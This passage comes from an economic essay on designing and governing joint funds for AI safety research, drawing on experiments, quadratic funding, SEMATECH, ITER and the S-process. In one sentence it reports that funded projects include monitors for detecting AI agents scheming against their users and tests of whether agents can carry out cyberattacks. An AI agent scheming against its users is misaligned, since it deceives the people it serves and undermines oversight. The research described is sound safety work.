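The money in that proposal goes to good causes in general, which need not include safety research, but a research pool could use the same trigger. The number of competitors it requires matters a great deal, because a clause that requires every AI company in the world to join lets any one of them block it, so the outcome depends on the least interested company.

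### Everyone pays the lowest amount proposed

In another arrangement, each member proposes a contribution and everyone must pay at least the smallest amount proposed. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) tested this rule in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, using a game with ten players. Each unit contributed is worth 10 points to every player, but contributing q units costs the contributor q² points, so each additional unit costs more than the last. If all players consider only their own payoffs, they each give 5 units and end up with 475 points, whereas they would each end up with 2,500 if they all gave 50 units.

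Suppose all ten players must contribute the lowest amount any of them proposes. A player's own proposal then matters only if it is the lowest, and in that case raising it raises everybody's contribution, up to the best level of 50. If somebody else has proposed less, proposing 50 does no harm. A player can therefore propose 50 without fear of paying while the others don't, a fear that is well founded with ordinary voluntary contributions.

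The arrangement is less secure when players can stay out. If a coalition always does what is best for its members, the stable size in this game is again three. The three give 15 units each and have 575 points, while the seven outsiders have 775. In theory, requiring members to give only half of what would be best for the coalition should raise the stable size to six. Each of the six would still give 15 units, because the required contribution per member rises with group size, so total contributions would rise from 80 to 110 units.

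Dannenberg and colleagues report that a coalition with fixed, full demands attracted few members, as predicted, and that lowering the demands did not attract more. But when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal applied to all, coalitions were larger and contributions rose substantially. The players seem to have been more willing to accept terms they helped set. There is also a strategic explanation. Members can propose a high minimum when everyone has joined and a low one when somebody is missing, which punishes absence without cancelling the agreement. Once two members have proposed a low minimum, no single member can raise the one that applies.

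Contributions were still lower when some players stayed outside, because members were less willing to give while others paid nothing. When the game forced all ten players to take part, groups often came close to the best possible result. This supports using the rule to set payments, but it does not solve the problem of getting everyone to join.

Real parties also differ more than these players did. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, ran experiments in which people with different costs and benefits negotiated contributions to a public good. Taking part was voluntary. Some groups negotiated one commitment that applied to everybody, such as a common minimum carbon price in climate policy. Others made individual pledges, as countries do under the Paris Agreement, or negotiated a package with a separate commitment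 for each member, as in the Kyoto Protocol. The common commitment led to more cooperation than either alternative, with or without enforcement, and it benefited the most from enforcement. A negotiator who offers more under a common commitment also asks more of everyone else, while a larger individual pledge raises only the contribution of the party making it.

When parties differ greatly in size, the common commitment should be a percentage. Suppose A, B and C have research budgets of 600, 300 and 100 million dollars. Each proposes a percentage of its budget to pay into the pool, and all pay the lowest percentage proposed. If all three propose 10 per cent, the pool gets 100 million. If C instead proposes 4 per cent, the pool gets only 40 million. A and B can volunteer more than the minimum, but they would have no assurance that C would do the same. They might do better to leave C out and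 contribute 90 million between them. The rule works best among parties that want roughly the same level of effort, because a single reluctant member can lower everyone's payment.

### Quadratic funding

The devices so far use only the parties' own money. *Quadratic funding*, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019), adds a subsidy from outside. Parties give whatever they like to whichever projects they like, and a sponsor tops up each project. If the contributions to a project are c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the project receives

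(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

A project with one contributor gets no subsidy, because squaring the square root of its contribution gives back the same amount. If three parties give 4 million dollars each, the project receives (2 + 2 + 2)² = 36 million, of which 24 million is subsidy. If one party gave the whole 12 million, the project would receive only 12 million. The formula gives larger subsidies to projects with broader support because a project that several parties pay for is probably useful to more than one of them.

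Each of the three laboratories gives 16 million, and the project receives (4 + 4 + 4)² = 144 million, which is the efficient amount. If one laboratory gives another dollar, the project's funding rises by the sum of the square roots of all the contributions divided by the square root of that laboratory's own, which is 12/4, or 3 dollars. At 144 million, each further dollar of research is worth a third of a dollar to the laboratory, so the extra 3 dollars are worth the dollar it gives. In general, each party pays a fraction of each extra dollar of funding, and these fractions add up to one. When each party has given as much as it wants, its marginal benefit equals its fraction, so the parties' marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost, which is Samuelson's condition.

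A laboratory also gains more by contributing, which leaves it 80 million ahead. If it gave nothing, the other two would still give 16 million each, the project would receive 64 million, and the laboratory would gain 64 million.

But this depends on the subsidy of 96 million, twice what the laboratories give. If they had to raise the subsidy themselves, each would pay 32 million more and have a net gain of 48 million, less than it could get by staying out while the other two funded their own project. This is the Saijo and Yamato problem. A sponsor with less money can reduce the top-up, but that weakens the laboratories' incentive to give. If it pays half the formula's top-up, each laboratory gives about 10.7 million and the project receives 64 million instead of 144 million.

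The formula is also easy to abuse. A laboratory that gives 16 million under its own name gets no top-up if nobody else contributes. If it passes the money through four shell organisations in gifts of 4 million, the project receives (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 64 million. Two real companies can do much the same by agreement. Suppose each has a project that the other doesn't want. If each gives 10 million to its own project, neither project gets a top-up. If each instead gives 5 million to both projects, each project receives 20 million, and the sponsor has paid 20 million in total for research that only one company wants in each case. A few large AI developers that already meet regularly could easily make such an arrangement, and it might be difficult to tell apart from honest support for each other's work.

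In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Cristian Trout proposes using this formula to top up developers' contributions to safety research. The money would come from a compulsory fee on each large training run, based on how risky experts judged the system to be. The fee is also meant to guide the research. Because developers want lower fees, they should support projects that reduce the risks the government has asked the experts about, so the government would need to do little vetting.

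The plan solves the two problems that defeat a voluntary version. The subsidy comes from mandatory fees, which a developer must pay even if it supports no projects. Trout acknowledges that the matching needs defences against companies funding one another to get a bigger top-up, and against one company posing as several. He suggests heavy fines and modest rewards for whistleblowers to deal with collusion in the survey of experts, and a government could use the same penalties for the matching. It could also check who owns each contributor. Without a government, a rich foundation could pay the subsidy and set conditions for receiving it. Trout also says that quadratic funding needs more testing.

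### Too many projects to choose from

Parties that want to contribute may still fund nothing if they spread their money over too many projects. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, studied this with 240 people at the University of Bologna. Participants played 12 rounds in groups of four, and each received 55 tokens a round. A token was worth 2 points to a player who kept it. A project paid out only if the group gave it at least 132 tokens, so a group could fund only one project a round. Every player then received 1 point for each token in the project plus a bonus, normally 30 points. Tokens given to a project that fell short were lost. If all four players gave 33 tokens to the same project, each would get 206 points, compared with 110 if they all kept their tokens.

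| Projects on offer | Average contribution | Rounds in which a project reached its target |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37.4 | 81% |
| Four identical | 28.3 | 48% |
| Four, one with a higher bonus | 36.2 | 81% |
| Four identical, one highlighted at random | 30.2 | 63% |
| Four, one with a lower bonus | 27.2 | 38% |

Contributions fell by about a quarter when groups had four identical projects to choose from instead of one. In the first round, three quarters of the groups with a single project funded it, while no group with four identical projects funded any. The extra choices did no harm when one project was clearly the best, because everyone gave to that one. Highlighting a project at random seemed to help somewhat, but not reliably. In the last version, three projects offered a higher bonus than the fourth but were indistinguishable from each other. Players tried to fund those three and mostly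 failed, though they could have earned more by agreeing on the fourth, which stood out.

A fund for AI safety research may receive dozens of proposals of similar quality, so a shortlist or a credible public ranking could be worth more than it costs to produce. The experiment exaggerates the danger, though, because players couldn't talk to each other and lost everything they gave to a failed project.

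Donors can also form a pool, handing their money to somebody who chooses for all of them. *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods* (Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, 2019) added such an intermediary to the same game. The game now had 12 projects, four of them with a higher bonus, and the computer changed which four after every fourth round. In two versions, the computer picked one player each round as the intermediary, and the other three could transfer tokens to that player. The intermediary could keep the transferred tokens in one version but had to spend them on projects in the other. Seventy-two people played each version.

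| Version | Average contribution | Rounds in which a project reached its target | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 24.5 | 39% | 133 |
| Intermediary may keep the money | 16.7 | 30% | 128 |
| Intermediary must pass it on | 30.0 | 66% | 162 |

An intermediary that had to pass the money on raised the success rate from 39 to 66 per cent. The increase in contributions was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit probably came from sending the money to the same place. An intermediary that could keep the money did not help and probably made people give less. Players transferred a total of about 48 tokens a round to this intermediary, compared with 85 to the one that had to pass the money on, and the transfers fell over time.

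A pool's charter can impose the same restriction by requiring that contributions go to outside research and capping what the pool spends on its own staff. It would also have to bar a company that manages the pool from awarding grants to itself. But the players in this experiment all valued the projects equally and needed help only to agree on one. A, B and C want different research, so even an honest intermediary would have to favour some over others.

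## When members can leave

A member of a voluntary pool can stop paying if it dislikes how the others spend its money. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *exit*, which means leaving an organisation that disappoints you, from *voice*, which means staying and protesting. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave, but if leaving is easy, people may leave without complaining, and those who care most may leave first.

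### An unwritten veto

A member's right to leave can work as a veto even if the charter doesn't include a veto. It is weaker than a written veto because the other members can continue with the remaining money. A threat to leave works only if the member has a better option outside the group and its departure would hurt the others more than giving way would. How much its departure would hurt them depends mostly on its share of the funding.

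The table shows what happens to A, B and C if the whole 100 million goes to one programme. In each row, one party leaves and spends its money on its own favourite, while the others keep funding the winner.

| Rule | Winner | Party that gets nothing | Its payoff if it leaves | Effect on the winners' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority by money | I | B | 30 | A falls from 100 to 70 |
| Majority by money | I | C | 10 | A falls from 100 to 90 |
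| Equal vetoes (five orders out of six) | O | A | 60 | B and C fall from 100 to 40 |
| Vetoes by share | E | C | 10 | A and B fall from 100 to 90 |

None of the four programmes has the approval of all three parties, so a winner-take-all decision always leaves at least one party with nothing it approves of. That party does better alone, since even 10 million for its favourite is better than nothing. If each vote awards the whole pool and the losers don't expect to win later, the choice of voting rule can change which party leaves but can't keep all three together.

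If the parties can divide the money, threats to leave have more useful effects. A will leave unless evaluations get at least 60 million, because it can put 60 million into interpretability alone. C will leave unless oversight gets at least 10 million, if it expects A and B to carry on without it. B approves of both programmes, so it has no reason to refuse either demand. The split must then lie between 60–40 and 90–10, which is exactly the range of efficient and decomposable distributions. In this example, the right to leave protects each party about as well as a decomposable rule would.

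By threatening to leave, A can move up to 60 million dollars and C can move 10 million, so a party's unwritten veto grows with its share. The veto also grows with what the party could get by leaving. If a government matched part of A's independent spending, so that A could get a payoff of 80 alone, A would demand 80 million for evaluations. A foundation that had promised its donors to spend only through the pool would have little leverage, however much it paid. A company that would take its leading model with it could make a strong threat even if its contribution were small.

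One departure can also cause another. Suppose the pool needs two thirds of the votes, weighted by money, to approve a grant. A has 60 per cent, so it needs another member's votes. If C leaves, A's share of the remaining 90 million rises to two thirds, and it can put all the money into interpretability on its own. B then gets nothing and leaves too.

### Obeying a vote that went the wrong way

A member might accept a loss if it expects to win later. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, worked out when governments will do so if nobody can force them to comply. Their model describes joint actions that succeed only if every member takes part.

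Suppose three laboratories vote every year on whether to adopt a new shared safety test, which is useful only if all three run it. Each test is worth 10 million dollars to each laboratory. Running a test costs a laboratory either 4 million or 15 million, with equal probability, and only that laboratory knows which. A laboratory therefore gains 6 million if its cost is low and loses 5 million if its cost is high.

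Unanimity needs no enforcement, because a laboratory that would lose from the test can vote no and stop it. But it also blocks some tests that would bring a net benefit. When two laboratories have low costs and the third has a high one, the test would bring them 7 million in total, but the third votes no. Since none of them knows in advance whether its own cost will be high or low, all three would prefer a rule under which two votes are enough.

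The trouble is that the outvoted laboratory can refuse to run the test. Write b for the benefit, h for the high cost, and U(q) for a member's average gain per decision when q votes are enough. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a member values the next decision compared with the present one. If a refusal ends all future cooperation, an outvoted member obeys only if

h − b ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × U(q).

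The left side is what it saves by refusing now, and the right side is what it would lose later, because δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

In the example, all three laboratories have low costs one time in eight, and each gains 6 million. Exactly two have low costs three times in eight, and the average gain is 7/3 million. The average gain per decision under the two-vote rule is therefore 1.625 million. The condition becomes 5 ≤ 1.625 × δ/(1 − δ), which holds if δ is at least about 0.75. Less patient laboratories should use unanimity, because they will carry out what they decide, even though it brings them only 0.75 million per decision on average.

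Maggi and Morelli show that a compromise between the two rules doesn't help. If a larger group raises the required majority from, say, 60 to 80 per cent, an outvoted member still saves the same 5 million by refusing to pay, but the group passes fewer worthwhile proposals and so has less to lose. Only unanimity removes the temptation to refuse, because no member can be outvoted.

The weight δ depends on how often the laboratories vote and how stable their membership is, as well as on their patience. If they value next year at 0.9 of this year, they can sustain the two-vote rule with annual decisions, but not with a vote every four years, which lowers δ to about 0.66. Unstable membership has the same effect. With annual decisions and a 20 per cent chance each year that a change of leadership will end a laboratory's involvement, δ is 0.72. Under the model, majority voting therefore suits organisations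 that vote often and have stable members, and unanimity suits the rest.

In the model, frequent agreement among members strengthens the case for the two-vote rule over unanimity, because it makes future cooperation more valuable. If all three laboratories have the same cost half the time, and their costs are otherwise independent as before, the average gain under the two-vote rule rises to about 2.3 million and the required δ falls to 0.68.

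Compensation also helps. If the two winners each pay the loser 1 million, the loser saves only 3 million by refusing, and a δ of 0.65 is enough in the original example. But the winners must be willing to pay, and a laboratory that favours a test might vote no, hoping to be paid. Compensation also can't sustain majority rule if members care very little about the future.

When some decisions matter much more than others, the best arrangement may be unanimity for the high-stakes ones and majority rule for the rest. Maggi and Morelli point to the European Union, which decides most issues by majority but has kept unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members. They also suggest, without proving it, that when members differ in power, the best system may give a veto only to those who would lose least if the group broke up. A research pool that did this would be writing its strongest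 members' unwritten vetoes into its charter.

In this model, one refusal ends cooperation for everybody, which is so harsh that the members would be tempted to forgive each other and start again. Maggi and Morelli propose expelling the offender instead, which hurts the others less. But expulsion is a weak punishment if the pool publishes its research, because a former member can still read it. The members of such a pool therefore need to be more patient than the formula suggests.

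### Taking turns or dividing the money

The same reasoning applies to A, B and C if they vote for one programme every year. Suppose the pool chooses evaluations with probability p and oversight otherwise. In an oversight year, A gets nothing if it pays and 60 if it keeps its money for interpretability. If it stays, it can expect 100p in each later year, compared with 60 on its own, so it pays only if δ is at least 0.6/p. C faces the same choice in evaluation years, when it could keep its 10 million for verification, and it pays only if δ is at least 0.1/(1 − p).

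With p at 0.75, A needs a δ of 0.8 and C needs only 0.4. The arrangement is easiest to sustain at p = 6/7, where both need 0.7. The Nash product rule divides a single year's money in the same proportions.

If the parties divide each year's money that way, every party gets something each year. A gets about 86 a year, compared with 60 alone, so it has no reason to leave, however impatient it is. Taking turns makes sense only when a programme needs the whole pool at once.

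### SEMATECH and its departing members

Few research pools have had as many well-documented departures as SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American semiconductor companies formed in 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The Department of Defense paid just under half of its budget of about 200 million dollars a year. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each company paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of 1 million and a maximum of 15 million dollars, and could leave after giving two years' notice.

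The minimum and maximum dues favoured large companies. One with sales of 50 million dollars paid 2 per cent of its sales, while one with sales of 3 billion paid half a per cent. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, includes interviews with executives of ten companies that had stayed out. Most said the main reason was that they were too small to afford the minimum dues. It is unclear whether lower dues would have brought them in, since half of the executives thought SEMATECH was already making the American industry at least moderately more competitive.

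SEMATECH's founders planned to spend more than 80 per cent of the budget internally, mainly on building and running a fabrication plant for testing manufacturing methods. In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers. SEMATECH then moved money towards strengthening those suppliers, and by 1991 about 48 per cent of its budget went to outside research, according to GAO.

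Some members had joined SEMATECH for its original programme and left after it changed how it spent the pooled money. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed in January 1993. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that SEMATECH had turned from developing processes for advanced chips to giving cash to equipment companies.

The benefits of membership had also become less exclusive. At first, suppliers couldn't sell equipment developed with SEMATECH's help to outsiders for a year, and members had exclusive use of its intellectual property for two years. After strong criticism from equipment makers and non-members, SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule in late 1991 and later dropped the intellectual property rule. Members kept only a right to buy new equipment six to nine months early. The first two departures came within months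 of the change. Both companies gave a different reason, so the timing is only weak evidence that the change led them to leave, but it did mean that companies gave up less by leaving.

Eleven members stayed, which may have saved them money. Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of 71 companies, six of them members at some point, between 1970 and 1993. They estimated that membership reduced a company's total research spending, including its dues, by about 1.4 per cent of sales, or some 300 million dollars a year across the members in their sample. They attributed the reduction to members no longer duplicating each other's work.

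This estimate is shaky. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but couldn't reproduce many of the published results. Twelve of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making or designing semiconductors. With more companies and data up to 1998, Flamm and Wang still found large margins of error and conclude only that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They add that lower spending doesn't show what kind of research the consortium did or whether it deserved a subsidy.

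A safety pool could have the same effect. If a company pays 10 million dollars into the pool and cuts its own safety research by 15 million, total spending falls. The company may learn just as much if the cuts remove duplicated work, but outsiders who want more research in total would need to look at members' own research budgets as well as their contributions.

When the federal subsidy ended in 1996, the remaining companies kept paying dues, and Flamm and Wang report that they contributed more than they had while the government was matching their money. This is better evidence that the companies found membership worthwhile, since they could have left for free research elsewhere.

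SEMATECH members also used the exit clause to protest. In 1998, SEMATECH began admitting foreign companies through a new body, International SEMATECH. That year, according to Tech Monitor, Motorola gave two years' notice that it would withdraw unless the research priorities moved closer to its own interests. It said the priorities had changed when the new members joined. Motorola was paying $20 million a year, about a seventh of the budget. Conexant and Lucent had reportedly had doubts too, but SEMATECH had persuaded them to stay.

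In Hirschman's terms, Motorola combined exit and voice. The notice period gave SEMATECH two years to negotiate before it lost any money, which made the notice more useful as a complaint than an immediate departure would have been.

Members sometimes leave because they are short of money rather than in protest, and a better way of choosing research wouldn't keep them. According to an executive quoted by Semiconductor Digest, Samsung and LG left an international SEMATECH project on larger silicon wafers for this reason and would otherwise have continued.

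### Choosing programmes one by one

American electricity companies founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972. Members traditionally paid dues based on their size and received the whole research programme. In the 1990s, as parts of the United States opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities had stronger reasons to cut costs and to avoid paying for research that helped their rivals. EPRI responded to their discontent by letting them choose individual programmes and pay only for those.

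SEMATECH later did something similar. In a press release, it invited equipment suppliers, chip-makers and others to join only its 3D chip-stacking programme, and promised them a part in setting that programme's direction. A company could then drop one programme without leaving SEMATECH altogether.

A menu of programmes removes the main reason for leaving in protest, but also makes it easier to free-ride on basic research. In our example, if A, B and C each subscribe only to their favourite programme, they are back at the default. A menu works best if members can see what others plan to support before choosing their own programmes.

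### A partner that left and came back

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The European Union covers five elevenths of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States cover one eleventh each. Its council must agree unanimously on the most important matters, such as the overall budget. It seeks consensus on other matters and, if that fails, holds a vote with weights that reflect contributions.

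The ITER fusion reactor project began in the 1980s with four partners: the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Japan and the European Community. By 1998 the expected cost was about 10 billion dollars. The US Congress objected to the cost and doubted that the partners would ever build the reactor, so it stopped US funding and the United States withdrew. The other three went on with a smaller design at roughly half the cost. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would return.

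The American exit didn't amount to a veto, because the other partners still thought the reactor was worth building. It may have added to the pressure for a cheaper one, but the other partners were also worried about the cost and had begun considering a smaller design before the Americans left.

The ITER agreement, signed in 2006, has strict exit terms. No member could give notice during the first ten years, and the European Union, as host, can't withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost. These terms suit a reactor because a half-built one is of little use.

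The rules on leaving didn't guarantee that ITER's members would pay on time. For 2008, the US administration asked Congress for 160 million dollars for ITER, and Congress provided about 11 million. The United States remained a member and kept its vote on the council. A government can therefore withhold most of a year's contribution without leaving, and its partners have no court they can use to make its legislature pay.

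### Terms that discourage leaving

A pool can adopt measures that make departures rarer or less harmful, but a party that expects to have trouble leaving may decide not to join. How much each measure deters a party from joining depends on who the party is and how well the spending rule protects it.

A *notice period* removes the quick gain from leaving after a lost vote. Suppose A, B and C take turns as before, and a contract obliges A to pay for the current year even if it leaves. If A loses this year's vote, it can't take back its 60 million, so it considers only later years. It expects about 86 a year inside the pool and 60 outside, so it stays. Even one year's notice is enough here, unless A can predict a run of defeats. However, a new member may run short of money while it is still obliged to pay. Two years' notice committed Motorola to another 40 million dollars. Dues based on sales,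 like SEMATECH's, reduce this risk because they fall when business is bad.

*Multi-year pledges* let a pool hire people and sign long contracts, but they also put members at greater risk if the spending rule is poor. If A promised 60 million a year for five years to a pool with equal vetoes and a single winner, its average payoff would be about 17 a year, or 83 in total, compared with 300 if it spent the money itself, so it would refuse to sign. The same pledge becomes reasonable under a rule that gives A a decent return every year. Restrictions on leaving take away members' unwritten veto, so written protections should replace it.

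A member can still break a pledge. With *escrow*, members pay in advance into an account held by a third party, which releases the money as the work proceeds. This protects researchers if a member stops paying, and it doesn't require the members to trust one another or a court to act quickly. Escrow costs members more than a pledge because they lose what they could have earned on the money. If A deposits 60 million one year early and could have earned 5 per cent on it, it gives up 3 million. The larger obstacle is that some legislatures approve spending one year at a time, so their governments may be unable to deposit several years' money even if they are willing.

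The pool could also make leavers *forfeit access* to its results, much as SEMATECH withheld its results from outsiders in its early years. This addresses free riding directly, but it suits manufacturing methods better than safety research. If a company leaves the pool and can no longer use a method for detecting deception in its models, part of the loss falls on the people those models affect. Secrecy would also deter foundations and governments that join to help the public. A pool can instead withhold early briefings, a seat on the committee that chooses research, or time on a shared computing cluster. These are worth less than the research, so they will persuade only members that are already close to staying.

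*Opt-outs* deter joining the least, since no member has to pay for a programme it rejects. But members may leave shared work unfunded. A small compulsory budget with optional programmes around it, as at ESA, is a reasonable compromise. If a tenth of each contribution went to a compulsory budget for work that all members needed, votes on that budget would decide how to spend 6 million dollars of A's money, 3 million of B's and 1 million of C's. C could tolerate losing every one of those votes if it gained more than 1 million dollars from the optional programmes.

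Opt-outs can also hurt the programme that a member drops. If A ends a $60 million contribution to evaluations halfway through a study, the researchers may have to stop even though A remains in the pool. A fair limit is to let members choose before a programme starts and hold them to their choice until the current grants end. A minimum participation clause could apply again at each renewal, so that no member has to continue alone after the others have left.

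## Joint funds for AI safety research and who decides in them

Joint funds for AI safety research are young and small compared with SEMATECH, which spent about $200 million a year. In most of them, an administrator or a panel chooses the grants, and the payers don't vote.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced AI models. In October 2023 the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists the funders as the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The announcement doesn't give each funder's contribution, so outsiders can't compare a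 funder's influence with its share of the total.

The funders chose the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, to run the fund. An advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers was to support it. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian gave the first grants to researchers it had approached, without an open competition. The fund supported only research on AI models that companies had already deployed, which excluded a lot of research before anyone reviewed a proposal. For example, work on a new kind of system designed to be provably safe would not have qualified.

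The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the AI Safety Fund as a $12 million initiative and reports that the first round awarded $4 million to 12 recipients. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund itself. Late that year the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* attributes the choice to "a rigorous review process" but doesn't say who the reviewers were, how they combined their opinions or whether a funder could object.

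The second round did pay for some work that companies had neglected. Two of the 11 projects concern systems in which several AI agents interact, a subject on which Delaney and colleagues found no papers by the three leading companies. Other projects include monitors to detect AI agents scheming against their users and tests of whether agents can carry out cyberattacks.

Meridian's closure also moved the fund closer to the companies. The Forum's board has one member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum doesn't list Amazon or Meta among the fund's supporters, and the philanthropic funders have no seat on the board. The Forum's descriptions of the fund don't make clear whether the board has a say in grants. If it does, Amazon and Meta have more formal power over grants than the foundations that paid for them.

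They contain no exit terms either. A payer that withdrew now would probably do little harm, because the payers committed their money at the start and the Forum has already awarded most of it. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, and the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to further research. The payers' next important decision is whether to refill the fund.

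Some of the work the fund pays for is not a public good. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote a 322-question test that measures how well an AI model can help with laboratory work on viruses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the test is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another grantee has written roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, but won't release them until after a review of whether they could help an attacker.

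### Company money in a government fund

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project to fund independent research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Business Today reports that OpenAI promised the project 7.5 million dollars in February 2026, which brought the total to more than 27 million pounds. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of that. Individual projects typically receive between 50,000 and 1 million pounds, and some also get computing resources and expert advice.

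The institute selects the projects through its own grantmaking process, while Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers OpenAI's grant. OpenAI pays a fifth of the cost and said its money would not influence the selection. If that is true, its Banzhaf index is zero. Almost every rule in the earlier sections would give a party paying that share some protection for its money.

OpenAI had a reason to accept these terms. According to Business Today, it wanted to support research in fields such as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science that would still be useful if current approaches fail on more advanced systems. If a company wants ideas its own staff are unlikely to have, steering the money towards its own plans would defeat that purpose. A company also risks less by giving up control when the sum is small relative to its budget.

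OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out indirect influence. The institute may hope for another contribution and avoid choices that would annoy a large donor, which is another case of the unwritten veto. If OpenAI gave nothing more, the institute would lose about a fifth of the fund, enough for about six of its largest grants, but it could continue with the rest. Keeping the government is more important, since it also runs the selection.

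### A joint call on one topic

In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's research agency ARIA and others backed a joint call for research on multi-agent safety. Funders that agree on a topic first need to leave less for a panel to decide, and each knows roughly what its money will buy, as with an optional programme at the European Space Agency.

In the worked example, A and B could back a call on evaluations, and B and C could back one on oversight, without anyone's money going to research they reject. But A and C have no approved programme in common, so they could never back the same call, and B would still have to decide how to split its 30 million dollars between the two calls. Multi-agent safety suits a joint call because the interacting systems may belong to different companies, and a company that studies only its own system sees only part of the problem.

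### The S-process step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, has a much more explicit rule called the *S-process*. One round in 2021 allocated 9.6 million dollars as follows:

1. Tallinn drew up a list of possible *recommenders* to judge the applicants. He chose the final group partly at random, aiming for a mix of views and of new and returning members.
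2. The recommenders declared their conflicts of interest. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about that applicant but could not give it money.
3. For each applicant, every recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the decline between the two. They could also value holding money back for a later round.
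4. The recommenders investigated applicants and met several times to discuss them. Software pointed out where they disagreed, and they revised their numbers until a deadline.
5. The funders decided how much money each recommender would direct.
6. A program then gave the recommenders turns. On each turn it allocated 1,000 dollars to whichever applicant that recommender valued most at the margin, given what the applicant had already received from everyone.

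The funders keep the last word. They choose the recommenders, set their budgets and can adjust the result before they donate.

### Two recommenders and three applicants

Suppose three teams apply for money, one working on interpretability, one on evaluations and one on verification. The recommenders are Priya and Tom, and the table shows how much each of them values the first dollar given to each team.

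| Recommender | Interpretability | Evaluations | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The values fall in a straight line and reach zero when a team has 800,000 dollars. Each 1,000 dollars for interpretability therefore lowers Priya's value for the next dollar by 0.01.

If the funders let Priya and Tom direct 200,000 dollars each, Priya gives her first 1,000 dollars to interpretability. Another 1,000 dollars there is then worth 7.99 to her, which is still more than 6, so she gives that to interpretability too. The value reaches 6 only when her money runs out. Tom spends his whole budget on verification in the same way. The evaluations team gets nothing, although both recommenders think highly of it.

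A rule that maximised the sum of the two recommenders' values would do nearly the opposite. The first dollar for evaluations is worth 12 to Priya and Tom together, compared with 8 for the first dollar to either of the other teams. The next table compares the two rules for two pool sizes.

| Pool | Rule | Interpretability | Evaluations | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | S-process | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
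| $400,000 | Highest combined value | 50,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| $800,000 | S-process | 320,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| $800,000 | Highest combined value | 200,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |

Priya and Tom would both prefer the highest combined value in either case, by their own numbers, so the S-process is not Pareto efficient here. The cause is the same as in the default, where A and B each fund their favourite and neither funds evaluations. The program spends Priya's money without counting what a dollar for evaluations would be worth to Tom.

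The bias towards favourites weakens as the pool grows, because the favourites run out of good uses for money. In the 2021 round, money was so plentiful that any recommender directing the whole amount would have sent a substantial part of it back. An applicant then needed only one recommender who thought that funding it was better than saving the money.

There are good reasons to accept the bias. Some of the most valuable research looks likely to fail, and a committee that needs broad agreement may never fund it. Under the S-process, one convinced recommender is enough to get it funded. Recommenders also gain nothing by inflating all their numbers. If Priya multiplied hers by ten, the program would spend her money exactly as before, but under a rule that maximized combined value, she would control most of the pool.

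She could still gain from a more selective lie. Suppose the pool is 800,000 dollars and Priya claims that evaluations are worthless. Her whole 400,000 dollars then goes to interpretability, while the evaluations team still gets about 114,000 dollars from Tom's money. By her true values, Priya does about 4 per cent better than if she had been honest. If Tom tells the same lie, evaluations get nothing and both do worse than if they had been honest. The recommenders' discussions make such lies harder to keep up, and the funders do not have to invite a dishonest recommender again.

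Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate how much money they can use. If the interpretability team convinces Priya that it could use 1.6 million dollars instead of 800,000, the value she places on each additional dollar falls half as fast, and the team receives 400,000 dollars instead of 320,000, even though its first dollar is no more useful than before.

A recommender in this process can't veto an applicant. If Tom thought the interpretability research was dangerous, the money Priya directs would still go to it unless he changed her mind or the funders stepped in. The funders can also change the outcome by changing each recommender's budget. If they let Priya direct 600,000 dollars and Tom 200,000, verification drops from 320,000 dollars to 200,000, while interpretability gets about 371,000 and evaluations about 229,000. In 2021 the largest recommender budget was about twice the smallest.

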